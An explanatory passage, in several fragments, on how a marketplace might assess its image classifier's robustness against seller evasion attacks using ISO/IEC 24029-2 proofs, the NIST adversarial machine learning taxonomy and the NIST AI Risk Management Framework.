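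The company still chooses the range and the property. One of the standard's examples is a proof that a picture of a car keeps its label under every rotation of up to five degrees. Such rotations are closer to what a seller might do than changes within an ℓ∞ budget. The standard also warns that a proof about one test image doesn't extend to the others. The marketplace's 410 certificates are also local, so the company shouldn't describe them as a proof of stability for all uploads.

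European standards bodies collaborated on ISO/IEC 24029-2, but that doesn't automatically mean a company can use it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. It also covers only proofs, so the attack test and the search for untested routes need other guidance.

The US taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues is voluntary and helps mainly with the threat model. It gives each kind of attack an identifier, such as NISTAML.022 for evasion and NISTAML.025 for black-box evasion. If the marketplace uses these identifiers in its list of tested and untested routes, readers can look up exactly what each entry means. The engineers should check the corrections first, because the taxonomy's publication page has carried a notice since June 2025 about an error on page x, in the list of identifiers.

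The taxonomy takes its concepts of security, resilience and robustness from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. A company using that approach judges all three by risk, which depends on how far a possible event threatens the system and how severe the outcome would be. Accuracy under attack measures only part of that risk, so the analyst also has to include how often sellers try to cheat and how much each success costs. How much risk is acceptable depends on the application, so Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation, and the marketplace has to justify its 35% from its own costs.
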